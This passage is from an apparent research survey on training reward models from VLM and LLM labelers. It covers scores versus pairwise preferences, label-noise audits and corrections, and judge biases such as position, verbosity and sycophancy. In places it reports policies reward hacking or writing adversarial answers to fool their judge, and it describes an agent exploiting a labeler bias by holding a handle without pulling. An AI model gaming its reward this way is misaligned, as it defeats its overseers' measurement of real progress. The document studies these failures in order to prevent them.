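Suppose a labeler scores equal numbers of images from two kitchens. In the dark kitchen, it gives 0 to a mug on the counter and 0.5 to a mug in the robot's hand. In the bright one, it gives 0.2 and 0.7. The mug in the hand scores 0.5 higher in both. Suppose also that nine out of ten images from the bright kitchen show the mug on the counter, nine out of ten from the dark kitchen show it in the hand, and the reward model can't represent the effect of the lighting. Regression then predicts the average score for each position, which is 0.18 on the counter and 0.52 in the hand. The gap shrinks to 0.34 because most of the counter images come from the bright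 kitchen, where scores are 0.2 higher. Comparing images within each kitchen gives the correct gap of 0.5.

Fitting differences discards information about the overall level. If all the answers to a prompt are much alike, their differences are small and the reward model has little to learn from. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, neither loss is always better. Fitting differences removes the bias from uneven generosity, but it can make the estimates vary more from one dataset to another. Which loss is better depends on the features and the size of the bias.

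This gives some reason to prefer comparisons when one reward model has to serve many tasks, but little reason when there is a single task with a fixed camera, as with the drawer. If the labeler scores every drawer image 0.2 too high, the order of the images stays the same. By this argument, preferences should have compared most favorably with scores in ALFRED, which has 20 instructions and ten kitchens, and Luu and colleagues did compare only segments that shared an instruction. Preferences still did much worse than scores there. The shortage of labels explains this better than anything inherent in comparing. The theory also somewhat overstates the case for preferences, since a difference of 0.5 between two scores carries more information than the answer "the second is better".

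### Newer studies from language-model training

Much of the recent evidence comes from training language models, where the agent writes text and another model judges it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same pipeline to train policies with judges that score one answer and with judges that compare two. It used both types of judge with and without lengthy reasoning before the judge answers.

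Whether the judge reasoned mattered much more than whether it gave scores or compared pairs. With either format, a policy trained by a reasoning judge did well according to a stronger "gold-standard" judge, while a policy trained by a judge without reasoning learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses (reward hacking). However, with both formats, the policies trained by reasoning judges did well partly by writing adversarial answers, which also earned high marks from the judge in a public benchmark. The paper describes its pairwise experiments as an initial investigation. They took about six times as long as the scoring experiments on the same hardware, so pairs would have compared less favorably at equal compute.

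Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained policies on comparative judgments from a reasoning model. These policies did better than ones trained with a conventional reward model, which outputs a number without reasoning. But the reasoning model had also gone through reinforcement learning, partly on answers from the policy it would later judge. The gain could therefore have come from the reasoning or from that training, rather than from using comparisons instead of scores.

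Another of their experiments doesn't compare formats but is more useful here. They trained a small language model on math problems, rewarding each correct answer, and changed only the program that checked the answers. The model's average benchmark score started at 13.3. It rose to 31.8 with a large language model as the checker and to 16.3 with a checker based on fixed rules, but fell to 9.5 with a small model made for checking answers. On 168 difficult cases, the small checker had agreed with people 83% of the time, and the large one 95%. Few differences between scores and preferences in this literature are as big as the difference between those two labelers.

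"Pointwise" can describe the label, the loss or the reward model's input, so some comparisons that sound relevant don't test the choice of label. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports that a pairwise reward model predicted preferences between images of generated vehicles with 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for a pointwise one. Both models trained on preferences, but the pairwise model took the two images together as input, while the pointwise model scored each separately. The result therefore concerns the design of the reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found the opposite for text. Their models that took both answers as input and chose the better one reached at most 90.0% on RewardBench, below every model in the table above.

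Preferences and scores can also be combined. *Think Before You Score* (2026) trains a reward model for image generation on preferences, to make it good at telling similar images apart, and then has it score images one at a time while the policy trains. If the policy produces eight images per prompt, this takes eight evaluations. Comparing every pair would take 28, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders, and the answers might contradict each other. Most robotics systems that use preferences already train a reward model on them and use its scores to train the policy.

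### What a fair test would hold fixed

The same labeler should produce both the scores and the comparisons, with the same chance to reason and the same description of partial progress. The goal should also be worded to work for both. Given "Move the cube into the hole; closer is better", a labeler would know how to compare two failures and what deserves the top score.

Both methods should judge the same segments. A set of 1,000 images gives 1,000 score queries or 500 pairwise queries, so the two methods can't match in both images and queries. The simplest solution is to report results at several budgets, counted both by images and by queries. This would also show whether preferences fail at 75 labels per task but work at several thousand. If the labeler rates every step of a long segment, it should also compare segments step by step, or else give one rating for the whole segment.

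The loss needs separate treatment, because a new kind of label usually brings a new loss with it. Three versions are enough to pull them apart:

1. Train a reward model on scores with regression or a rating loss.
2. Turn the same scores into pairs and train with Bradley-Terry.
3. Ask the labeler for preferences on those pairs and train with Bradley-Terry again.

Versions 1 and 2 differ in the loss, while versions 2 and 3 differ in the question put to the labeler, so any difference in results within each pair comes from that change. All three need the same reward model design and similar care with unbalanced data and wrong labels. Choices that need tuning, such as the number of rating levels, should be made on tasks that don't count toward the result.

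*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) is a good example of how to compare the effects on the policy. It compares a reward from a judge that answers yes or no about a single response with a reward based on comparative evidence. The same frozen language model is the judge in both cases. The policies have the same starting point, data, number of attempts and training settings, and only the task reward differs.

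The last requirement is more runs. In Katkuri and colleagues' door-closing experiments, a single method's success rate typically had a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points across seeds. At that level, a standard significance test would need about 50 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. The three studies in the table used three, five and ten runs.

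## Measuring label noise and training in spite of it

In several of the comparisons between scores and preferences, label quality mattered more than label format. A few hundred queries are enough to measure that quality roughly before training. This measurement also helps in choosing a remedy, because some remedies assume that errors are random, and a VLM's errors mostly aren't.

### Auditing a few hundred labels

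The simplest audit compares the labeler's answers with known outcomes. A simulator can provide how far open the drawer is in each image, and on a real robot someone can measure it for a few dozen recorded attempts. The test images should include an untrained agent's failures as well as good runs, since failures make up most of the early training data.

Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by the gap in task progress, such as how much further open the drawer is in one image than in the other. In each group, they counted how often the VLM agreed with the benchmark's reward, disagreed with it, or gave no preference. As the gap grew, correct answers generally became more common, and wrong and undecided answers became rarer. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening the drawer and pushing the soccer ball. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task, but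 this shows only that the VLM did better than guessing.

Sorting by gap matters because a single accuracy figure can hide very different error rates. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Gap in progress | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Error rate among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35 | 25 | 40 | 42% |
| Medium | 65 | 15 | 20 | 19% |
| Large | 88 | 4 | 8 | 4% |
| All pairs | 188 | 44 | 68 | 19% |

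The last column leaves out undecided pairs because most programs discard them before training. The overall rate of 19%, based on 232 decided pairs, has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin is about 12 points for pairs with small gaps, so an audit should include extra pairs of that kind.

Repeating identical queries measures a labeler's consistency but not its accuracy, since it can make the same mistake every time. In their ten repeats at temperature zero, Luu and colleagues also compared Gemini's "bad" and "good" ratings, leaving out "average", with whether the task was complete in each image. The ratings were 90% accurate for sweeping a puck into a hole, 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for the soccer task. Some of the drawer errors may arise because the benchmark counts a drawer as open only beyond a set distance.

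Accuracy varied by only about 4 or 5 points between the ten trials, and Luu and colleagues concluded that the inconsistencies were minor. But average accuracy can be stable even when individual ratings are not. If each of 100 images had an independent 35% chance of a wrong rating in every trial, accuracy would also vary by only about 5 points. A better measure is how often each image gets the same rating across trials.

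### How flipped preferences shrink the reward gaps

Suppose an error-free labeler would prefer B over A with probability p, and that a fraction e of all answers come out reversed. The recorded label favors B if the labeler prefers B and the answer isn't flipped, or prefers A and it is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If error-free labels would favor response B over response A 90% of the time, but 20% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded labels favor B only 74% of the time. This lowers the reward gap estimated by the Bradley-Terry model from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

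| Flip rate | Recorded preference for B if p = 0.9 | Fitted gap | Recorded preference for B if p = 0.99 | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 89% | 2.11 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 79% | 1.35 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 70% | 0.83 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 60% | 0.40 |

The better segment keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. For example, one gap may be about twice another without flips but only 1.3 times as large with 20% flips. An agent choosing between a small, likely improvement and a large, unlikely one could therefore choose wrongly even though every pair is in the right order.

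Flips also increase the number of labels needed to estimate p to a given precision. For a pair with p near 0.5, a flip rate of 20% multiplies that number by about 2.8, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 25.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, attribute the damage from individual labeling mistakes to the Bradley-Terry gradient, which is larger for labels to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model correctly scores one option 2.20 higher than the other, a wrong label produces a gradient nine times as large as a correct label does.

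### Scatter, drift and clumping in scores

Random errors in scores do less damage than flipped preferences. Suppose a labeler replaces 20% of its scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. A segment whose correct score is s then receives an average score of 0.8s + 0.1, so a shut drawer averages 0.1 instead of 0, and a fully open one averages 0.9 instead of 1. Regression learns these averages. Every difference between scores shrinks by a fifth, so the relative sizes of improvements stay the same.

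A drifting scale is harder to average out. If the labeler gives half-open drawers 0.4 in early rounds and 0.6 in later ones, the agent's newer behavior will seem better than it is. A fixed model that answers each query separately has no memory that could cause this drift, but the scale could still shift when a provider updates the model or when the scene changes, as in the earlier example of the two kitchens. Scoring the same 20 reference images in every round would reveal a change in the model. Preferences avoid the problem if the shift affects both segments equally.

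Clumping means the labeler uses only a few values, as Gemini apparently did when it gave most drawer images a 0. If every drawer less than half open gets a 0, the scores can't show progress during the first half of the task, and repeating the queries will only return more zeros. An audit can detect clumping by counting how often two segments with clearly different progress get the same score.

### Why random flips are the wrong model

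The flip formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. But a labeler with an average error rate of 20% could instead get four-fifths of the pairs right every time and the remaining fifth wrong every time. If the flips are random, enough data recovers the right order for every pair. If the errors always fall on the same pairs, the reward model learns the wrong order for those pairs, and more labels only make it more confident.

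Other errors are milder than random flips. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, compare random flips with uncertainty that depends on the reward gap. In the second case, the labeler answers as if every gap were divided by a number ω. If ω is 2, gaps of 2.20 and 4.60 become 1.10 and 2.30, and their ratio stays the same. Most of the extra mistakes fall on close pairs, where they matter less.

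Im and Li also prove that, with enough data and good separation between the two kinds of example, a language model can learn to tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly, even with a flip rate approaching 50%. The proof covers random mistakes, but not a labeler that misjudges a particular kind of image.

VLMs have trouble with particular kinds of image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered only 75% and 69% correctly. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Errors about position are especially relevant to robot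 tasks, where a labeler mostly judges positions.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of question groups it answered correctly every time by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by only 3 in vision. Failure rates on these questions overstate how often a VLM would fail on ordinary robot images, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on visual tasks that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

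### Testing noise that depends on the segments

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such errors affect training. They began with oracle labels and reversed 10% to 40% of them, choosing which ones in several ways:

- Similarity noise makes a flip more likely when two segments are alike. One version compares the segments directly, and another compares encodings from a neural network.
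- Magnitude noise makes a flip more likely when the robot uses much more torque in one segment than in the other.
- Margin noise flips the pairs for which the current reward model predicts nearly equal totals.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the others.

The tasks included a simulated walker, a running robot called HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot. The main training method was RIME, which was designed for random flips. It filters out labels that differ strongly from the reward model's predictions and reverses some of them. The table gives the average final return over five runs with 30% of labels flipped, where higher is better.

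| Which labels flip | Walker | HalfCheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar segments, compared directly | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar segments, compared by encoding | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Large difference in torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Small predicted margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Direct similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Encoded similarity and margin | 267 | 433 | 150 |
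| Torque and margin | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Every kind of structured noise did more damage than random flips on HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot, but most kinds did less on the walker. Standard deviations across runs ranged from about 50 to 230, so many individual differences are uncertain. With only 10% of labels flipped, structured noise gave a lower return than random flips in 83% of comparisons across the three tasks.

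Margin noise is hard for RIME to detect because the wrong labels don't clearly contradict the reward model's predictions. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, a flipped label stands out because its loss is 3.0 instead of 0.05. At 55%, the loss is 0.80 instead of 0.60, which is much harder to distinguish.

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods with no defense against noise. RIME failed to come first among the four in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. If the four methods were equally good, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time, so it did better than that on the walker and the four-legged robot. Li and colleagues present the results as evidence that explicit noise filtering can fail to generalize, but that evidence comes mostly from HalfCheetah. SURF often did worst, probably because it creates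 extra labels from its own reward model and so multiplies early mistakes.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, as the labeler. For comparison, they trained agents on labels with the same share of random flips.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with VLM labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
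| Balancing a pole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Balancing a pole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the smallest model was wrong almost half the time on the pole task, yet its labels trained a fairly good agent, while training failed completely when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's mistakes involved similar images. For example, if 80% of pairs look alike and a labeler guesses on those but gets only 5% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate is 41%, but the agent can still learn what to do from the clear pairs.

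They conclude that VLM errors resemble similarity noise. The other rows give less support to the idea that such errors are easier to learn from, because random flips led to better returns in four of the five. The two larger models also had only one run each. None of the agents solved the soccer task, where the goal sometimes hid most of the ball.

### Changing the loss

If the flip rate is known, the program can include it in the loss. Instead of −log P for the labeler's answer, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability, it uses

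−log[(1 − 2e)P + e]

When 74% of the recorded labels favor B and e is 0.2, this loss is lowest at P = 0.9, which restores the original gap of 2.20. The loss from a single wrong label is at most −log 0.2, or 1.61. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of correction for human labelers, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5%.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the flip rate, e. If the true rate is 20% but e is set to 10%, training recovers a reward gap of 1.39. If e is set to 30%, no probability below 1 can fit the labels, and training pushes the rewards apart without limit. Underestimating the flip rate is therefore safer than overestimating it.

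A single error rate also fits poorly when errors depend on the images. Suppose a program applies the overall 19% rate from the invented audit to every pair. For pairs with large gaps, where 4% of labels are wrong, the difference between the two rewards can grow without limit, as with the overestimate above. For pairs with small gaps, where 42% are wrong, the program would estimate a true preference of 60% as about 53%. It could use a different rate for each kind of pair, but it would have to estimate the gap from the images because the true progress is unknown during training.

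The mean absolute error doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate. For a pair, this loss is 2(1 − P), where P is again the probability of the labeler's answer. A flip changes a loss of L into 2 − L, so with random flips the average loss is

(1 − e)L + e(2 − L) = (1 − 2e)L + 2e

As long as e is below 50%, the reward model that minimizes this average also minimizes the loss on clean labels. The drawback is that the loss is lowest when P is 1 whether the preference is 74% or 99%, so the labels no longer determine the size of the gap.

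This may be another reason, besides ambiguous pairs, why Luu and colleagues saw only a slight gain from it with pairwise preferences. The proof also assumes that labels are flipped at random. If the labeler is usually wrong about a certain kind of pair, the loss pushes the reward model toward the wrong answer.

### Leaving labels out or asking again

Discarding the pairs that a labeler marks as unsure removes only those it recognizes as difficult. Wu and colleagues also try to avoid asking about difficult pairs. They found that VLMs answered more often, and more accurately, when the two segments were easy to tell apart. Their system, SPEAR, trains a small network to predict the probability that the VLM will answer, then multiplies it by the expected information from the label. A pair with expected information of 0.6 and a 30% chance of an answer scores 0.18, so it ranks below a pair with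 expected information of 0.3 and a 90% chance, which scores 0.27.

SPEAR succeeded in about 88% of attempts across six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65% for Wang and colleagues' method. Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of that gain, because SPEAR also starts training with a reward function written by the VLM and uses a new prompt that has the VLM describe each segment separately before comparing them. Wu and colleagues changed the prompt because the VLM had mixed up details between the two segments and favored one position. This position bias needs a separate test.

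Another option is to ask the labeler the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the error rate falls to 10% with three answers and 6% with five. But if half of the errors come from pairs the labeler always gets wrong, three answers reduce the error rate only to 13%, and no number of repeats can bring it below 10%.

Kelly and colleagues found that consistent failures are common. They counted a group of four related questions as reliable only if a model answered all four correctly in four tries each. About half of the shortfall on this measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six recorded attempts. Asking several models may not help much either, since they often fail on the same image. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of 18 models failed on the same version. The extra queries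 could instead label new pairs, which would also let the reward model average out random errors.

Repeats are more useful for deciding which labels need a better labeler. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a similar split, in which a lightweight model supplies noisy preferences and selected queries go to a person or a large VLM.

A program can also remove suspicious labels after collecting them. For scores, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, match labels to the reward model's predictions for similar texts. They leave a set share of the labels unmatched, those that fit worst with their neighbors, and exclude them from training. They report that this method outperformed existing ones. An automatic error detector they ran on UltraFeedback, a large dataset labeled by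 a language model, flagged about 6% of the labels. The true error rate could be higher, because methods that look for inconsistency tend to miss mistakes the labeler makes consistently.

### Learning from the preferred segments as a group

Rajaram and colleagues avoid fitting individual pairs. Their method, SARA, works in four steps:

1. It splits up the labeled pairs and puts the preferred segments in one set and the rejected ones in another. Segments from tied pairs go into both.
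2. It divides each set at random into two subsets, and a neural network turns each subset into a single vector, a list of numbers that summarizes it.
3. Training brings the vectors of the two preferred subsets closer together and moves them away from the rejected ones. The program reshuffles the subsets in each pass through the data, so the network has to find what most preferred segments have in common.
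4. The network then encodes the whole preferred set as one vector. The agent's reward at each step is the similarity between this vector and the encoding of its behavior so far.

A bad segment mislabeled "preferred" usually has little in common with the rest of its set, so it barely affects the final vector. Rajaram and colleagues tested this on six tasks, using existing datasets with 100 to 500 labeled pairs per task. The labels came mostly from people. They flipped up to 40% of the labels at random and compared SARA with three other methods. The first fits a Bradley-Terry reward model, the second does the same but drops the highest-loss pairs, up to 30% of the total, and the third trains a policy without a reward model. The table shows each method's normalized return, averaged over the six tasks.

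| Flip rate | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry, dropping high-loss pairs | No reward model | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA was only about one point ahead of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when few labels were flipped, but almost 11 points ahead when 20% were. Dropping high-loss pairs helped at flip rates of 20% and 40% but hurt slightly at lower rates, presumably because it removed correct labels. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each method is statistically significant, but they treat the four flip rates for each task as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

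The SARA paper does not test the method on labels from a VLM or during live training, and VLM errors could undermine how it works. If a VLM regularly prefers images in which the gripper hides a shut drawer, many of the preferred segments will share that feature, and SARA would then treat it as part of good behavior.

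## Testing for position, verbosity and related biases

Wu and colleagues rewrote their prompt partly because the VLM favored one of the two positions in it. A simple test for this position bias is to ask about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and count how often the labeler picks the same position both times. Other biases favor a feature of the behavior itself. The best known is verbosity bias, a preference for the longer of two equally good answers. The swap test can't detect these biases, and they damage a reward more than position bias does.

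### The swap test

Suppose a labeler answers "first" on 30% of pairs regardless of content and judges the other 70% correctly. If the program puts each pair in random order, the better segment comes first half the time, so half of those "first" answers are right by chance and 15% of all labels are wrong. If the program queries each pair in both orders, the labeler gives inconsistent answers on exactly those 30% of pairs. Keeping only the consistent pairs removes all of these errors, but it takes twice as many calls and discards 30% of the pairs.

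*RLAIF vs. RLHF* keeps every pair and averages the labeler's probabilities over the two orders. If the labeler strongly favors whichever segment comes first, the pair therefore counts as a tie. A tie is reasonable if the labeler falls back on position because the two segments are equally good, but not if it does so because it can't detect the drawer.

The swap test measures a reversal rate and a net lean, which can differ a lot. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the labeler's preferred response changes when the order is swapped. The net lean is how far its share of "first" answers departs from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. In the example above, the reversal rate is 30% and the net lean is 15 points. A labeler that answered "first" in both orders on 15% of pairs and "second" in both orders on another 15% would have the same reversal rate but no net lean.

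A labeler may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so some reversals have nothing to do with position. Asking about some pairs twice in the same order shows how common this is. But a consistent labeler can still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of text. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 across identical runs, yet it had the largest bias, at 19 points.

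### Why random order helps with one kind of bias only

If a program always showed the agent's newer behavior second, a labeler that favored the second position would make the newer behavior look better than it is. Randomizing the order prevents this because each segment is equally likely to come first. For the labeler in the example, the remaining effect of the bias is like randomly flipping 15% of the labels, which shrinks the reward gaps but keeps their order.

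A bias toward a feature of the behavior doesn't cancel out. Suppose two images show the drawer equally far open, but the gripper touches the handle in only one. If the labeler picks that image because of the contact in 30% of such pairs and splits its other choices evenly, it prefers the touching image 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives touching the handle an extra reward of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The agent can collect this reward at every step by holding the handle without pulling. The labeler passes the swap test because it gives the same answers in either order.

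### How often labelers reverse themselves

Most of the measurements come from text. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* ran the swap test on summaries with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The largest model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. On those pairs, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the middle one chose the second position 91% of the time and the smallest chose it 99% of the time.

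Small models still do badly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent answers on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Stronger models do better, at least on pairs with a clear difference. Norman and colleagues ran the swap test on 16 of their models and found a median reversal rate of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on the harder set. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not hold for a labeler that reasons before answering.

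Reversal rates are much higher for pairs that are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared summaries of the same news article, matched for length. With no option to call a tie, the models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judging advertising in chatbot answers averaged 31%, and the best still had an error rate of 24%. An agent's recent attempts are often close in quality too, so these higher figures are probably the better guide for training.

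The layout of the prompt can change which position a labeler favors. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary in first position in both orders on 52% of pairs, and the one in second position in both orders on 1%. When they put the article at the end, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the models favored the summary next to the article. Placing the goal before or after the two images in a robot prompt could have a similar effect, and a swap test on a few hundred pairs would show whether it does.

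A labeler that shows little position bias on one task can show much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot answers. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second in both orders.

Letting the labeler call a tie was not enough on its own to make its choices consistent when the order was swapped. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to their basic prompt, inconsistency rose in six of the eight combinations, because models often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first. In a prompt that had the model judge four criteria separately, adding both the option and a written analysis of each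 summary before the judgment cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. Much of this reduction came from ties, since the models named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases. Wang and colleagues' two-call prompt for robot images also combines a written analysis with a way to decline, which may be part of why it works.

### Longer answers

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, first had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. They therefore turned to a dataset of human choices between chatbot conversations and defined verbosity bias as a difference between two error rates:

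P(labeler disagrees with people, when people chose the shorter answer) − P(labeler disagrees with people, when people chose the longer answer)

A labeler with no length preference should score about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both disagreed with people much more often when people preferred the shorter answer than when they preferred the longer one.

But human mistakes can produce a positive score even for a perfect labeler. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people choose wrongly 20% of the time regardless of length. They then choose the shorter answer in 38 pairs, 14 of them wrongly, and the longer answer in 62 pairs, 6 of them wrongly. A labeler that is always right would disagree with people in 37% of the first group and 10% of the second, which gives it a "verbosity bias" of 0.27. People in this dataset did tend to prefer longer answers,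 so some of GPT-4's 0.328 may also come from human mistakes.

Measurements on newer models seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the judge's choice on MT-Bench and got values below 0.011 for all 21 models. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, and subtracted the share of choices for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Three of the five models he tested clearly favored length:

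| Labeler | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be better or worse for many reasons, which can hide a preference for padding. Soumik's pairs isolate that preference, but with only 50 pairs, the values for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no bias. All five models still favored useful length, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one was a cut-off version of it.

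Length also mattered in Zarei and colleagues' summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs at first, but only 57% after the researchers gave all summaries the same length budget. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can hold more facts.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five models strongly preferred content with headings, bullet points and similar markup to the same content without them, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the same four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

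### Confident, dense and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether preferences are easier to mislead than scores. They call a feature a distractor if it appeals to the labeler but has nothing to do with what the prompt asks it to judge, and they used three:

- assertiveness, a confident and authoritative tone
- prolixity, which here means denser and more technical wording as well as more of it
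- sycophancy, an overly polite and agreeable tone

The labelers were two Llama and two Qwen models, one small and one large from each family. For preferences, each model judged a pair of answers in both orders, and the program combined the two judgments. For scores, each model rated one answer at a time from 1 to 7.

One dataset was MT-Bench, with answers by six chatbots to 80 questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each labeler preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and asked again. On average, the rewritten loser became the winner in about 35% of cases when labelers gave pairwise preferences and 9% when they gave scores. The three styles had about the same effect.

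The other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts that combine a question with three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs. A program can check whether a response follows the rules, so the researchers could make pairs of responses that followed them equally well and differed only in style, for which the right answer is a tie.

| Labeler | Flipped preferences | Flipped scores | Ties between equal answers, preferences | Ties between equal answers, scores |
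|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Position bias is unlikely to explain the flips, since every preference already combined both answer orders. Larger models' preferences flipped no less often than those of small models. However, any rewording can change a close verdict. Using a neutral paraphrase as a control would show how many of the flips the style itself caused. On open-ended questions, some readers might also consider a more confident answer better.

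### Do steady scores miss real differences?

A labeler that gave every answer a 4 would never flip and would call every pair of equal answers a tie. It would get perfect results on both tests but be useless for training. The low flip rate for scores could therefore mean that distractors have little effect on them, or only that the scores are too coarse to show most differences between answers.

Tripathi and colleagues found some evidence against the second reading. They compared answers that followed all three formatting rules with answers that broke one, two or three of them, and made the worse answer more assertive. Preferences became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate. So the scores did reflect broken rules, but those are fairly plain defects, and the result doesn't show that scores would reflect subtler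 ones.

Scalar scores can be too coarse to capture subtler differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two directly. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and the two scores tied on 59.8% of pairs. In direct comparisons, it called a tie on 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favored one answer. The direct comparison nearly always picked a winner on these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could detect many differences that its scores didn't show.

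When Landesberg had models choose the best of four answers under a strict token limit, though, scores did better than a full set of comparisons. *J1* (2025), which trains models to judge in both formats, describes the same trade-off. Judges that compare answers can reverse their verdict when the order changes, while judges that score them can give two answers the same score. Averaging scores over several runs reduced these ties.

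A fair test of a labeler for the drawer task would need two sets of pairs. In the first set, the drawer is equally far open and only the gripper or the lighting differs, so the labeler should report a tie. In the second, only how far the drawer is open differs, by a couple of centimeters, so the labeler should pick the more open one. The labeler that always answers 4 would tie every pair, so it would pass the first set and fail the second.

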